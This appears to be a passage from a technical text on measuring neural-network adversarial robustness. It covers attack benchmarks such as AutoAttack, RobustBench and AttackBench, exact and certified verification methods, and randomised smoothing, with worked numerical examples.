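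A network trained against a strong search still needs to be tested with a different one. The sTRADES network from the previous section, trained against sparse PGD, withstood sparse PGD far better than it withstood Sparse-RS. Tests should also cover values of ε beyond those used in training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, trained digit classifiers to resist changes in a few sensitive directions, which they computed from a local linear description of the network. Against a standard set of searches, these classifiers were as robust as ones trained with 40-step PGD when the ℓ2 change was at most 1.2% of the image's length. They were less robust for larger changes, which a test at 1% alone would not have shown.

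Adversarial training with multi-step PGD has the best record so far. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the robustness claimed for it, and their searches left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Johnson and Rim wrote in August 2026 that it had consistently withstood adaptive evaluation. This record supports the first premise better than any single failed search, because many people had the chance to try methods that the training was not designed to resist. The 47% is still an upper bound on accuracy under attack, and it applies to the networks tested, so a newly trained network needs its own searches.

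## How the strength of a search is measured

A tester who knows the true robustness margins can judge a search by how far its distances exceed them. Exact margins are available only for small networks, so testers usually compare searches on the same network and inputs. Every adversarial example can be checked, so the search that finds shorter distances or leaves a lower robust accuracy is closer to the true value. The comparison does not show how much closer a third search would come.

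### AutoAttack

The usual yardstick for fixed-size searches is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled from existing searches and their own Auto-PGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss
- targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a minimum-distance search
- the Square Attack, which uses no gradients

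Every setting is fixed in advance, and an image counts as robust only if all four searches fail on it. Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different searches. First, one search can fail almost completely on some classifiers, but in their tests at least one of the others always worked well. Second, two searches can have the same success rate but succeed on different images. If each succeeds on 40 of 100 images and 30 of these are the same, together they succeed on 50.

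In *RobustBench*, a project that ranks networks by robustness, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a robust network on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which it classified 46 correctly. A simple PGD search left 29 correct. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 27, and Auto-PGD with DLR then fooled the network on one more, leaving 26, a robust accuracy of 52%. The network's official figure from the full AutoAttack is higher, at 59.53%, even though the full AutoAttack is a stronger search, because it covers the whole test set and these 50 images were harder than average. Results from two searches are therefore comparable only on the same images.

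A single search can even rank networks in the wrong order. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracy for ImageNet networks under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images. For eleven of the networks, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Chen2024 is more accurate than the transformer XCiT-S12 under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%). PGD overestimates robust accuracy by different amounts for different networks, so subtracting a constant from its results would not correct them.

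### The RobustBench ranking

RobustBench ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or by a lower figure if anyone has demonstrated one. For CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the top result in April 2026 was 73.71%. That network was published in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' original adversarial training is 44.04%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the top two results in May 2026 were 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six of the 5,000 test images.

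For conventional networks, later searches have barely changed AutoAttack's results. On eleven CIFAR-10 entries, the networks' designers had added another targeted search to AutoAttack, and this lowered the figure by at most 0.13 points. On the top CIFAR-100 entry, a newer search gained 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. Networks with unusual components are a different matter:

| CIFAR-10 network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | What lowered the figure |
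|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, added to the fourth-ranked network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples transferred from a related network |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Another Auto-PGD run and 30 restarts of the Square Attack |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. Measured by AutoAttack alone, it raised the top-ranked network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Searches adapted to MeanSparse lowered that figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's. The same reversal happened with the fourth-ranked network, whose robust accuracy is 71.07% without MeanSparse, and with RobustBench's top CIFAR-100 network.

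### Scoring a search against a pool

AutoAttack provides a reference result but does not measure how close that result is to the best available. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured this in *AttackBench* by running a large pool of searches under equal conditions. They point out that papers proposing new searches usually compare them with older ones on different networks, with different settings and budgets.

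AttackBench stops any search that reaches 2,000 forward and backward passes on an image. It keeps the closest adversarial example found, even if the search would have returned a later, worse one. It runs fixed-size searches at several values of ε to find the smallest at which they succeed, so every search produces a distance for each image.

The shortest distance that any search in the pool finds for an image estimates that image's robustness margin. Scionis and colleagues, whose *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) builds on AttackBench, call the result for a whole set of images the attack frontier. It has its own robustness curve, which no single search in the pool can get below. A search's score depends on the area under its robustness curve, up to the value ε_min at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. A stronger search has a smaller area. If ρ(0) is the network's ordinary accuracy,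 the Attack Optimality Index is:

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area for the search) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area for the frontier)

The index is 0 if the search finds nothing at sizes below ε_min and 1 if its curve matches the frontier's. The area is easy to calculate by hand because it equals the average distance found, counting misclassified inputs as 0 and distances above ε_min as ε_min.

Suppose a network classifies three inputs correctly and two searches find these distances:

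| | Search A | Search B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Area up to ε_min = 6 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Index | 78% | 89% | 100% |

For search A, the index is (6 − 3.67)/(6 − 3), or 78%. Search B does better overall, although a test at a single ε could rank either one first. At ε = 1.5, A has broken one input and B none. At ε = 3, B has broken two and A still only one.

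A search with an index of 99% comes close to the best results in its pool, but those results may be far from the true margins. Suppose the true margins in the example are 0.5, 1 and 3, half the frontier distances. Then ε_min would be 3, and A and B would both score 44% against the true margins. Running both searches and keeping the shorter distances would score 67%, compared with 100% against the pool. Adding a better search to the pool can therefore change even the ranking of searches.

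### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 search methods. They averaged each implementation's index over five CIFAR-10 networks, then repeated the test with the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. No search reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best score under ℓ∞ was 97.6%, from a targeted version of Auto-PGD, and the best under ℓ2 was 92.9%. Most of the best searches shrink their step size as they run, and nearly all of them normalise the gradient or otherwise prevent its length from determining the step size.

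The choice of software affected the score as much as the choice of method. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART starts the search from five points by default instead of one, which used up the budget before the search could try smaller values of ε. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original version scored only 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which uses the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy, scored 97%.

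AttackBench also reports each search's success rate with no limit on perturbation size. This rate should be 100%, but one library's version of a boundary-following search succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm.

### Building an ensemble for a fixed budget

If different searches do best on different images, a tester has to decide how to divide a limited number of queries among the searches. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated this choice for a single ε, and Scionis and colleagues automate it for the whole robustness curve.

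The pool contains seven minimum-distance methods, including FMN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its radius as FMN does. Each method can also target any of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and five of the seven can start from any of five random points. A single run may use up to 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes separately. The ensemble starts empty. Each step gives one run more queries, in multiples of 100, choosing the run and the number of queries that raise the average index most per extra query. The ensemble is saved at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, which gives three ensembles, each an extension of the last.

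The test covered 30 robust networks, with 1,000 images for each. The team chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the division of queries was not specific to the networks used to choose it. Under ℓ∞, nearly three quarters of the largest ensemble's queries went to random restarts. Under ℓ2, targeted runs received the largest share, about 39%.

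The table gives the number of held-out networks, out of 13, on which each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. The first three result columns use the index, which covers the whole curve, and the last three use robust accuracy at the standard ε for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | Index, 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 | Standard ε, 4,000 queries | 8,000 | 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
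| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage was clearest under ℓ2, where the largest ensemble had an average index of 99.6%, compared with 97.1% for AutoAttack. On one ImageNet network at ε = 3, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3%, and the ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞ the averages were 99.6% and 99.2%, but AutoAttack was still stronger at the standard ε, by 0.2 points on average. Some of these differences amount to one image in 1,000. Under ℓ0, which counts the altered inputs, AutoAttack provides no baseline, and the largest ensemble's index ranged from 98.1% to 99.8%.

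The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the new ensembles, because their searches come from the pool that defines the frontier, which excludes AutoAttack's results. Including those results would have lowered the ensembles' index wherever AutoAttack found a closer adversarial example than the whole pool did. AutoAttack also reports only whether it succeeded at a given ε, so the team ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines run above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The comparison at the standard ε has neither problem, and it supports the same conclusion for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞.

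The pool also contains only gradient-based searches. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate networks with gradient masking or non-differentiable parts. On such a network, every search in the pool could fail and still score close to 100%. AutoAttack's Square Attack offers some protection, but the k-winners-take-all entry shows that one run may not be enough.

### How changing ε reorders the networks

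Even when the search is strong, a ranking at one ε can mislead, because robustness curves cross. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by AutoAttack's results at each of ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

The ranking of two networks at one perturbation size can differ from their ranking over a range of sizes. At the standard ℓ2 size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ∞ robustness has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. At larger sizes the second network has the higher robust accuracy, and the area under its curve of robust accuracy against size is slightly larger.

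For ℓ∞, the paper reports only one pair of networks whose order reverses beyond the standard ε, on ImageNet, and says no other case was observed. Its CIFAR-10 results suggest that there are others. The network with the largest ℓ∞ area has a robust accuracy of 66.5% at 8/255, while two other networks have 67.8%. RobustBench's figures indicate that it is also less accurate than both on unaltered images. Since its area is larger, it must be more accurate than each of them at some other perturbation size, most likely above 8/255.

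Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index to rank networks without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the longest distance that the ensemble needed on any of the networks, which gives a "defense frontier". A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. The divisor is the same for every network, so the ranking depends only on the average distance found. As with any average margin, a few very robust images can offset many fragile ones. Scionis and colleagues advise checking where along the curve robustness matters for the application.

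### Curves or a fixed test

Scionis and colleagues argue that benchmarks should report curves over perturbation size, because the standard ε is arbitrary and a network can do well there but collapse at slightly larger sizes. Their ensembles also let a tester choose the number of queries. With AutoAttack, that number depends on how many images survive, and it ranged from 192 to 7,006 per image on the held-out networks.

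They suggest using the smallest ensemble to reject weak candidates early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop, because further queries cannot raise the new curve. In their example, robust accuracy at 8/255 is 36.0% for the new network and 66.7% for the established one. This shows which network scores better in the benchmark, but not which is more robust, because a better search might also lower the established network's curve.

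The main argument for a fixed test is that it makes results comparable. Croce and colleagues accept that adaptive searches are valuable but note that these searches take a lot of time and differ between evaluations. They argue that a standard test can measure robustness accurately in most cases if the benchmark restricts which networks it admits. RobustBench therefore accepts only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Fixed settings also leave less room for mistakes like those that AttackBench exposed.

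Small departures from the standard can matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB, judging it too weak to affect the results, and used only a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, which is more than the gap between ninth and tenth place on CIFAR-10.

Designers can come to favour networks that happen to resist a fixed test. *RobustBench* therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive searches, and the corrected MeanSparse results show why this is useful. An engineer measuring a margin can learn more from the curve over the disturbances that the system will meet than from a result at the standard ε, which has no special status for this purpose. Running AutoAttack at a few points on that curve is still a useful check, because it includes a search that does not use gradients.

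## Exact answers and certified bounds

A search gives an upper bound on the robustness margin, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If a search finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.042 and a proof rules out any closer than 0.038, the margin lies between those two values, and better searches can only narrow that range.

Verifiers are programs that produce certificates. A complete verifier analyzes the network exactly and, given enough time, either proves that the permitted set contains no adversarial example or returns one. An incomplete verifier analyzes a simplified version that allows every output the network can produce and some that it can't. If none of the allowed outputs is wrong, the permitted set contains no adversarial example. If some are wrong, the network might not be able to produce them, so an incomplete verifier can prove robustness but not vulnerability.

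### A network as a set of constraints

A rectified unit with input z has the output h = max(z, 0). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each unit exactly with four inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the inequalities are:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

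When l = −2 and u = 3, setting a = 0 reduces the third inequality to h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 reduces the fourth to h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z. The variable a therefore switches the unit off or on. Everything else in the network is linear, and so is an ℓ∞ limit on the input. We can therefore use a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which commercial solvers exist, to check whether some permitted input gives a wrong class a higher score than the true class. The solver can also minimise the size of the change to the input, which gives the robustness margin.

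Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. Reluplex, an SMT solver for networks of rectified linear units, can determine whether any input within a given distance gets a different label. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used it in a binary search to find margins to within 0.001. They took the distance to an adversarial example from an ordinary search as the upper limit, ran Reluplex at half that distance, and kept halving the remaining interval. Starting from a distance of 0.042, this takes at most six runs.

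The same solver can handle the ℓ1 norm, because the identity |v| = max(2v, 0) − v expresses an absolute value using one rectified unit. An MNIST image then needs 784 extra units, one for each pixel, which slows the solver. In the worst case, the time for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of units whose state is uncertain.

### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation avoids this growth by tracking only the range of values that each unit can take. Consider a network with one input x, two rectified units and a score margin s:

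h₁ = max(2x, 0), h₂ = max(x + 0.5, 0), s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.7

Let the permitted set run from x = −1 to x = 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest version, proceeds as follows:

1. The input to the first unit, 2x, lies between −2 and 2. The input to the second, x + 0.5, lies between −0.5 and 1.5.
2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5.
3. The lowest conceivable score margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂: 0 − 1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8.

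The true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0, so the network is robust over the whole set, but the interval bound of −0.8 is too low to prove it. An output of −0.8 would require both h₁ = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0, and h₂ = 1.5, which happens only when x = 1. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently, although both depend on x. In deeper networks, this kind of error accumulates from layer to layer.

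CROWN and related methods keep part of the dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines. Over the permitted set, h₂ is at most 0.75x + 0.75, and h₁ is at least kx for any slope k between 0 and 2. The score margin is therefore at least (k − 0.75)x − 0.05. With k = 0, the lowest value of this bound is −0.8 again, but k = 0.75 removes the x term and raises it to −0.05. α-CROWN improves on CROWN by optimising such slopes.

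No choice of k gives a better bound than −0.05 here. Relaxing the exact encoding to a linear program, by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, also gives −0.05. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) examines how loose such relaxations are on trained networks. For ten MNIST images, PGD found distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The factor was below 1.5 on networks trained to have good certificates. Part of each gap may come from PGD overestimating the margin rather than from the relaxation underestimating it.

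### Branch and bound

The verifier can close the remaining gap by treating the two states of a unit separately. In the example, the first unit switches on at x = 0. For x below 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so s is at least 0.2. For x above 0, both units are on, so s is x + 0.2, which is also at least 0.2. Splitting on this one unit raises the lower bound from −0.05, which was inconclusive, to 0.2, the exact minimum.

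Branch and bound repeatedly splits the permitted set into parts and computes a lower bound on the score margin in each. It discards the parts whose bound is positive and splits the others again, so tight bounds keep the number of splits small. The lowest bound among all the parts applies to the whole set. If the verifier finds an input with a negative score margin in any part, it can stop, because that input is an adversarial example.

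*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to find a lower limit on the worst score margin and a new search to find an upper limit. The search writes each unit's input as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and at least one of them is zero. The unit's output is then p. This describes the rectified unit without a binary variable, so a solver for smooth problems can look for the lowest score margin. Like PGD, the solver may stop at a local minimum. The verifier uses the pattern of active units at that minimum to help choose its next split, and stops when the two limits are close enough for the user's purpose.

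### Lipschitz bounds and the CLEVER score

Dividing the score margin s(x) by L, the fastest rate at which it can change as the input moves, also gives a lower bound on the robustness margin. If L is valid only within a distance r of the input, the certified distance is the smaller of s(x)/L and r.

Adding up the largest effects of the units gives a crude value for L. In the two-unit example, the first unit can change s at a rate of 2 and the second at a rate of 1, so L is at most 3. At x = 0, where s = 0.2, this certifies a distance of 0.067. Because the two effects partly cancel, the true maximum rate is 1, which certifies a distance of 0.2. Both distances are very cautious, since no value of x makes this network's score margin negative.

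*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER for networks too large to verify. The method estimates L by computing the gradient at batches of random points in the ball, recording the largest norm in each batch, and using extreme value theory to extrapolate to the largest norm anywhere in the ball. Dividing the score margin by this estimate gives the CLEVER score. On three ImageNet networks, most scores were slightly below the distances found by Carlini and Wagner's search, which the paper takes as a sign that the search was close to optimal. That inference requires the CLEVER score to be a lower bound, because the gap could have been just as small if the score and the search had both overestimated the margin.

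Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, "An estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds the input to one of 255 steps before passing it to an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER's estimate is the one it would produce for a nearly constant network. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps cover a millionth of the range of a single input, 204,800 random samples will all miss them about 81% of the time. Rounding in the computer's own arithmetic can have the same effect, and CLEVER's output does not show when this has happened.

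Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool for designers, who know about any rounding step and can bypass it on the backward pass with BPDA. In their test on an ImageNet network, two such masking steps did not inflate the CLEVER score. For the class that the network scored second-highest, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with image compression.

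This answers the particular counterexample, but the estimate is still not a bound, because testers can bypass only the masking they know about, and a sample can always miss the steepest place. Weng and colleagues also derived a second-order formula from the gradient at the input and the maximum curvature in the ball. The formula would give a certificate if the curvature limit were proven, but they estimated that limit by sampling too. A CLEVER score is best read as a prediction of the margin, and like a failed search, it does not rule out closer adversarial examples.

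### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate for large networks by changing the classifier instead of analysing it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the original network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of that class under the noise, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of:

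R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −2.33, so R ≈ 1.16.

The proof uses the most vulnerable original network consistent with these probabilities, which separates the classes with flat boundaries at right angles to the change in the input. Moving the input by R shifts the centre of the noise by R/σ standard deviations towards the wrong class. In the example, a shift of 2.33 standard deviations lowers the first probability from 0.99 to 0.5 and raises the second from 0.01 to 0.5, at which point the prediction could flip.

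The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence, because the tester estimates the probabilities from a finite sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, and with p_B = 1 − p_A and σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is 1.91. More noise also extends the radius, but only while the network still recognises the noisy copies, and a σ of 0.5 is already severe on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

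*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) adapts the idea to networks that output a quantity. The smoothed prediction is the average output over the noise, and the certificate limits how far this average can shift. If C is the variance of the outputs under the noise and τ is the largest acceptable shift, the simplest version certifies a radius of σ√(ln(1 + τ²/C)). With σ = 0.5 and an output standard deviation equal to τ, the radius is 0.42.

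Their improved version also uses the gradient of the smoothed prediction. Write G for its length. The largest possible shift at distance R is then:

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G

In the same example, a gradient of zero raises the certified radius from 0.42 to 0.54 because it rules out the worst functions that the variance alone would allow.

### How close searches come to the exact answer

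The first comparisons with exact answers used tiny networks. Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's search on an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, for ten images and all nine wrong classes of each. Under ℓ∞, Reluplex found the exact minimum distance for 38 of these 90 problems. On those 38, the average distance was 0.042 for the search and 0.038 for the exact answer, and the search typically exceeded the exact distance by about 12%. These were the easier problems, with smaller distances than the full set, so the 12% may not hold for the rest.

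In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the distance the search had found. The gradient at the original image had led the search away from the nearest adversarial example and into a worse local minimum. A small first step towards the nearest example corrected this, but random first steps helped little. Random restarts are therefore a weaker safeguard than they appear when only a small region of starting points leads to the nearest example.

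On the 35 problems that Reluplex solved for both networks, adversarial training as a defence raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165. This is a factor of 4.2, close to the factor of 4.3 found by search alone, so the improvement on these inputs was real and masking could not explain it.

Tjeng and colleagues verified whole test sets rather than measuring distances. For the five MNIST cases below, their verifier found either a certificate or an adversarial example for every test image, so the middle column is the exact robust accuracy under ℓ∞. The first four rows show small convolutional networks, each trained to have good certificates at the stated ε. The last row shows an adversarially trained, fully connected network.

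| ε | PGD (upper bound) | Exact | Best earlier certificate (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| 0.1 (adversarial training) | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |

PGD came closer to the true value than the earlier certificates in every row, but its error grew from 0.3 percentage points at ε = 0.1 to almost 10 at ε = 0.4. For the last convolutional network, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 43% of the correctly classified images that had one.

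This is compatible with the modest 12% excess in distance. Training for robustness up to ε can leave many inputs with margins just below ε, where a small overestimate makes a vulnerable input look robust. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from one random start per image and checked how its success depended on the true margin. It nearly always succeeded when the margin was small and failed much more often as the margin approached ε. They point out that a network could look robust to PGD only because its adversarial examples cluster near ε.

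E-Globe gives a more recent comparison, using the lowest score margin instead of the distance. The table shows how far each method's average result was from the reference optimum, for ten MNIST images and a network with 100 hidden units.

| Method | Type of bound | Gap at ε = 0.01 | Gap at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | lower | 2.57 | 68.01 |
| CROWN | lower | 0.47 | 42.73 |
| α-CROWN | lower | 0.47 | 35.53 |
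| E-Globe's search | upper | 0.0004 | 0.43 |

A tenfold increase in ε made α-CROWN's gap 76 times larger. At ε = 0.1, its error averaged five times the size of the true value, so the bound is of little use without splitting. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with 512 hidden units, PGD's result was 0.17 above the reference at ε = 0.01 and 0.20 above at ε = 0.03, while the result of E-Globe's search was 0.0005 and 0.003 above.

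The comparison puts PGD at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues do not state how many steps or restarts PGD used, but its average time of 0.002 seconds suggests very few, while their own search often took several seconds. They also count a bound from PGD only when it finds an adversarial example, which happened for 42% of images at the larger ε and 21% at the smaller, even though the score margin at any permitted input is a valid upper bound on the minimum. Some of the reference values may not be the true minimum, because many of the exact runs on CIFAR-10 stopped at a time limit of 2,500 seconds, possibly before reaching the optimum.

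For regression, Zhang and Frank compared certified radii with the smallest changes that PGD found. Their network predicts by how many degrees someone has rotated a handwritten digit, and the certificate allows the smoothed prediction to move by 10 degrees. On 82 of 100 images, the certified radius averaged 0.146, the PGD distance averaged 0.504, and the ratio of PGD distance to certified radius averaged 3.41. On the other 18 images, PGD could not move the prediction far enough even at a distance of 5, so leaving them out lowers the average ratio. If their certified radii were typical, the ratio for each of these images would exceed 30.

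PGD found violations inside the certified radius on two images, in one case at 39% of the radius. This could not happen if the certificates were valid. Zhang and Frank attribute both cases to sampling error in the variance and gradient, and two failures in 100 are consistent with the confidence level they chose. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. A search can therefore check a statistical certificate, but some apparent violations may be noise because the smoothed prediction here is itself an average over random samples.

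### What limits verification

The number of units is a poor guide to how long verification takes. If bound propagation shows that a unit stays on or stays off throughout the permitted set, the unit is linear there and needs no variable. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 units each. The network trained for good certificates had an average of 121 uncertain units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The adversarially trained network had 546 and took 136 seconds.

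Their largest network had 107,496 units, of which about 1,900 were uncertain, and the verifier reached its time limit on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images. But that network classified just 27% of unaltered images correctly, because making it robust at ε = 8/255 had removed most of its accuracy.

A change to a network can raise its certified accuracy without making it more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took an MNIST classifier, zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second, and rescaled the rest. Certified robust accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%, but the share of images with a known error or adversarial example rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.0%. Certified accuracy improved mainly because the verifier ran out of time less often.

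Exact methods can be too slow even for much smaller networks. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, the time needed for an exact answer rose almost exponentially with the number of uncertain units. With more than about 120 uncertain units, their search was typically a hundred times faster than the exact solver.

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, reports that verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. Developers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, won from 2021 to 2023. Even this tool was too slow to give Bosman and colleagues dependable margins for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

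### How margins vary between inputs

Where verification is feasible, it can give the whole distribution of margins instead of a single robust accuracy. Bosman and colleagues estimated this distribution for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each network. For each image, they searched a grid of ε values from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, for the largest at which a complete verifier could prove the classification correct. The results are therefore lower bounds on the margins, usually within one step of the exact value. Time-outs and other errors left a wider gap in 61 of 2,301 cases.

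They ran two queries at once, which saves time because a proof of robustness at ε = 0.2 also holds at ε = 0.1, and an adversarial example found at ε = 0.1 also counts at ε = 0.2. Still, each image took almost two hours on average.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the margins follow a bell curve. This doesn't confirm that the margins are log-normal, and 100 images are too few to show much about the extremes. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the average above the median. With a median of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the natural logarithm, the average is 0.023, but about 8% of inputs have margins below 0.01.

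The margin distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, so a tester could estimate margins on these networks from either set. Images with large margins on one network tended to have large margins on others. Margins on most of the adversarially trained networks did not follow the log-normal pattern, which is a reason to measure each network's distribution instead of assuming its shape.

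### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one set of permitted changes to one input. A proof for every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1 does not cover a slight rotation that changes some pixel values by 0.5. Complete verifiers can also handle other sets defined by linear constraints, and unions of such sets, but the engineer has to choose the set. Proving robustness around 1,000 test images also does not prove it around a new image.

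The property that a verifier proves, called the specification, may fall short of what the user needs. Zhang and Frank certify that a prediction stays close to the smoothed network's original prediction, whether or not the original was accurate. In the digit-rotation test, about 2% of the predictions with a certified radius of at least 0.05 were wrong by more than 10 degrees on the unaltered image, even though the certificates of their stability were correct.

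Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. Goodfellow notes that on a digital computer every non-constant function changes in jumps, so the smoothness that a Lipschitz bound assumes never strictly holds. The solver also rounds. For example, E-Globe accepts a product of p and q as large as 0.00001 where the exact encoding requires zero. Such errors hardly matter for a certified score margin of 2, but they can matter for one as small as the 0.003 in the earlier 16-bit example.

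## Worst case and failure probability

Adversarial search measures how badly a network can fail, while engineers usually investigate how often it fails by testing random conditions. Severe failures can be rare. Suppose a network's error is 1% almost everywhere in the permitted set but 10% in a corner that makes up 0.05% of it. The worst-case error is 10%, the probability of encountering it is 0.05%, and there is a 61% chance that a test of 1,000 random conditions will include none from that corner.

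A failure probability requires a probability distribution over the permitted set, such as a uniform one, whereas a worst case requires only the limits of the set. Random testing gives an upper bound on the failure probability, at a stated confidence, while adversarial search gives a lower bound on the worst-case error.

### What random draws can prove

If each independent draw fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 draws, this chance is 2.5% at p = 0.37% and lower for any higher p, so 0.37% is the upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. If three of the 1,000 draws fail, the interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side, which lowers the limit for no failures from 0.37% to 0.30%.

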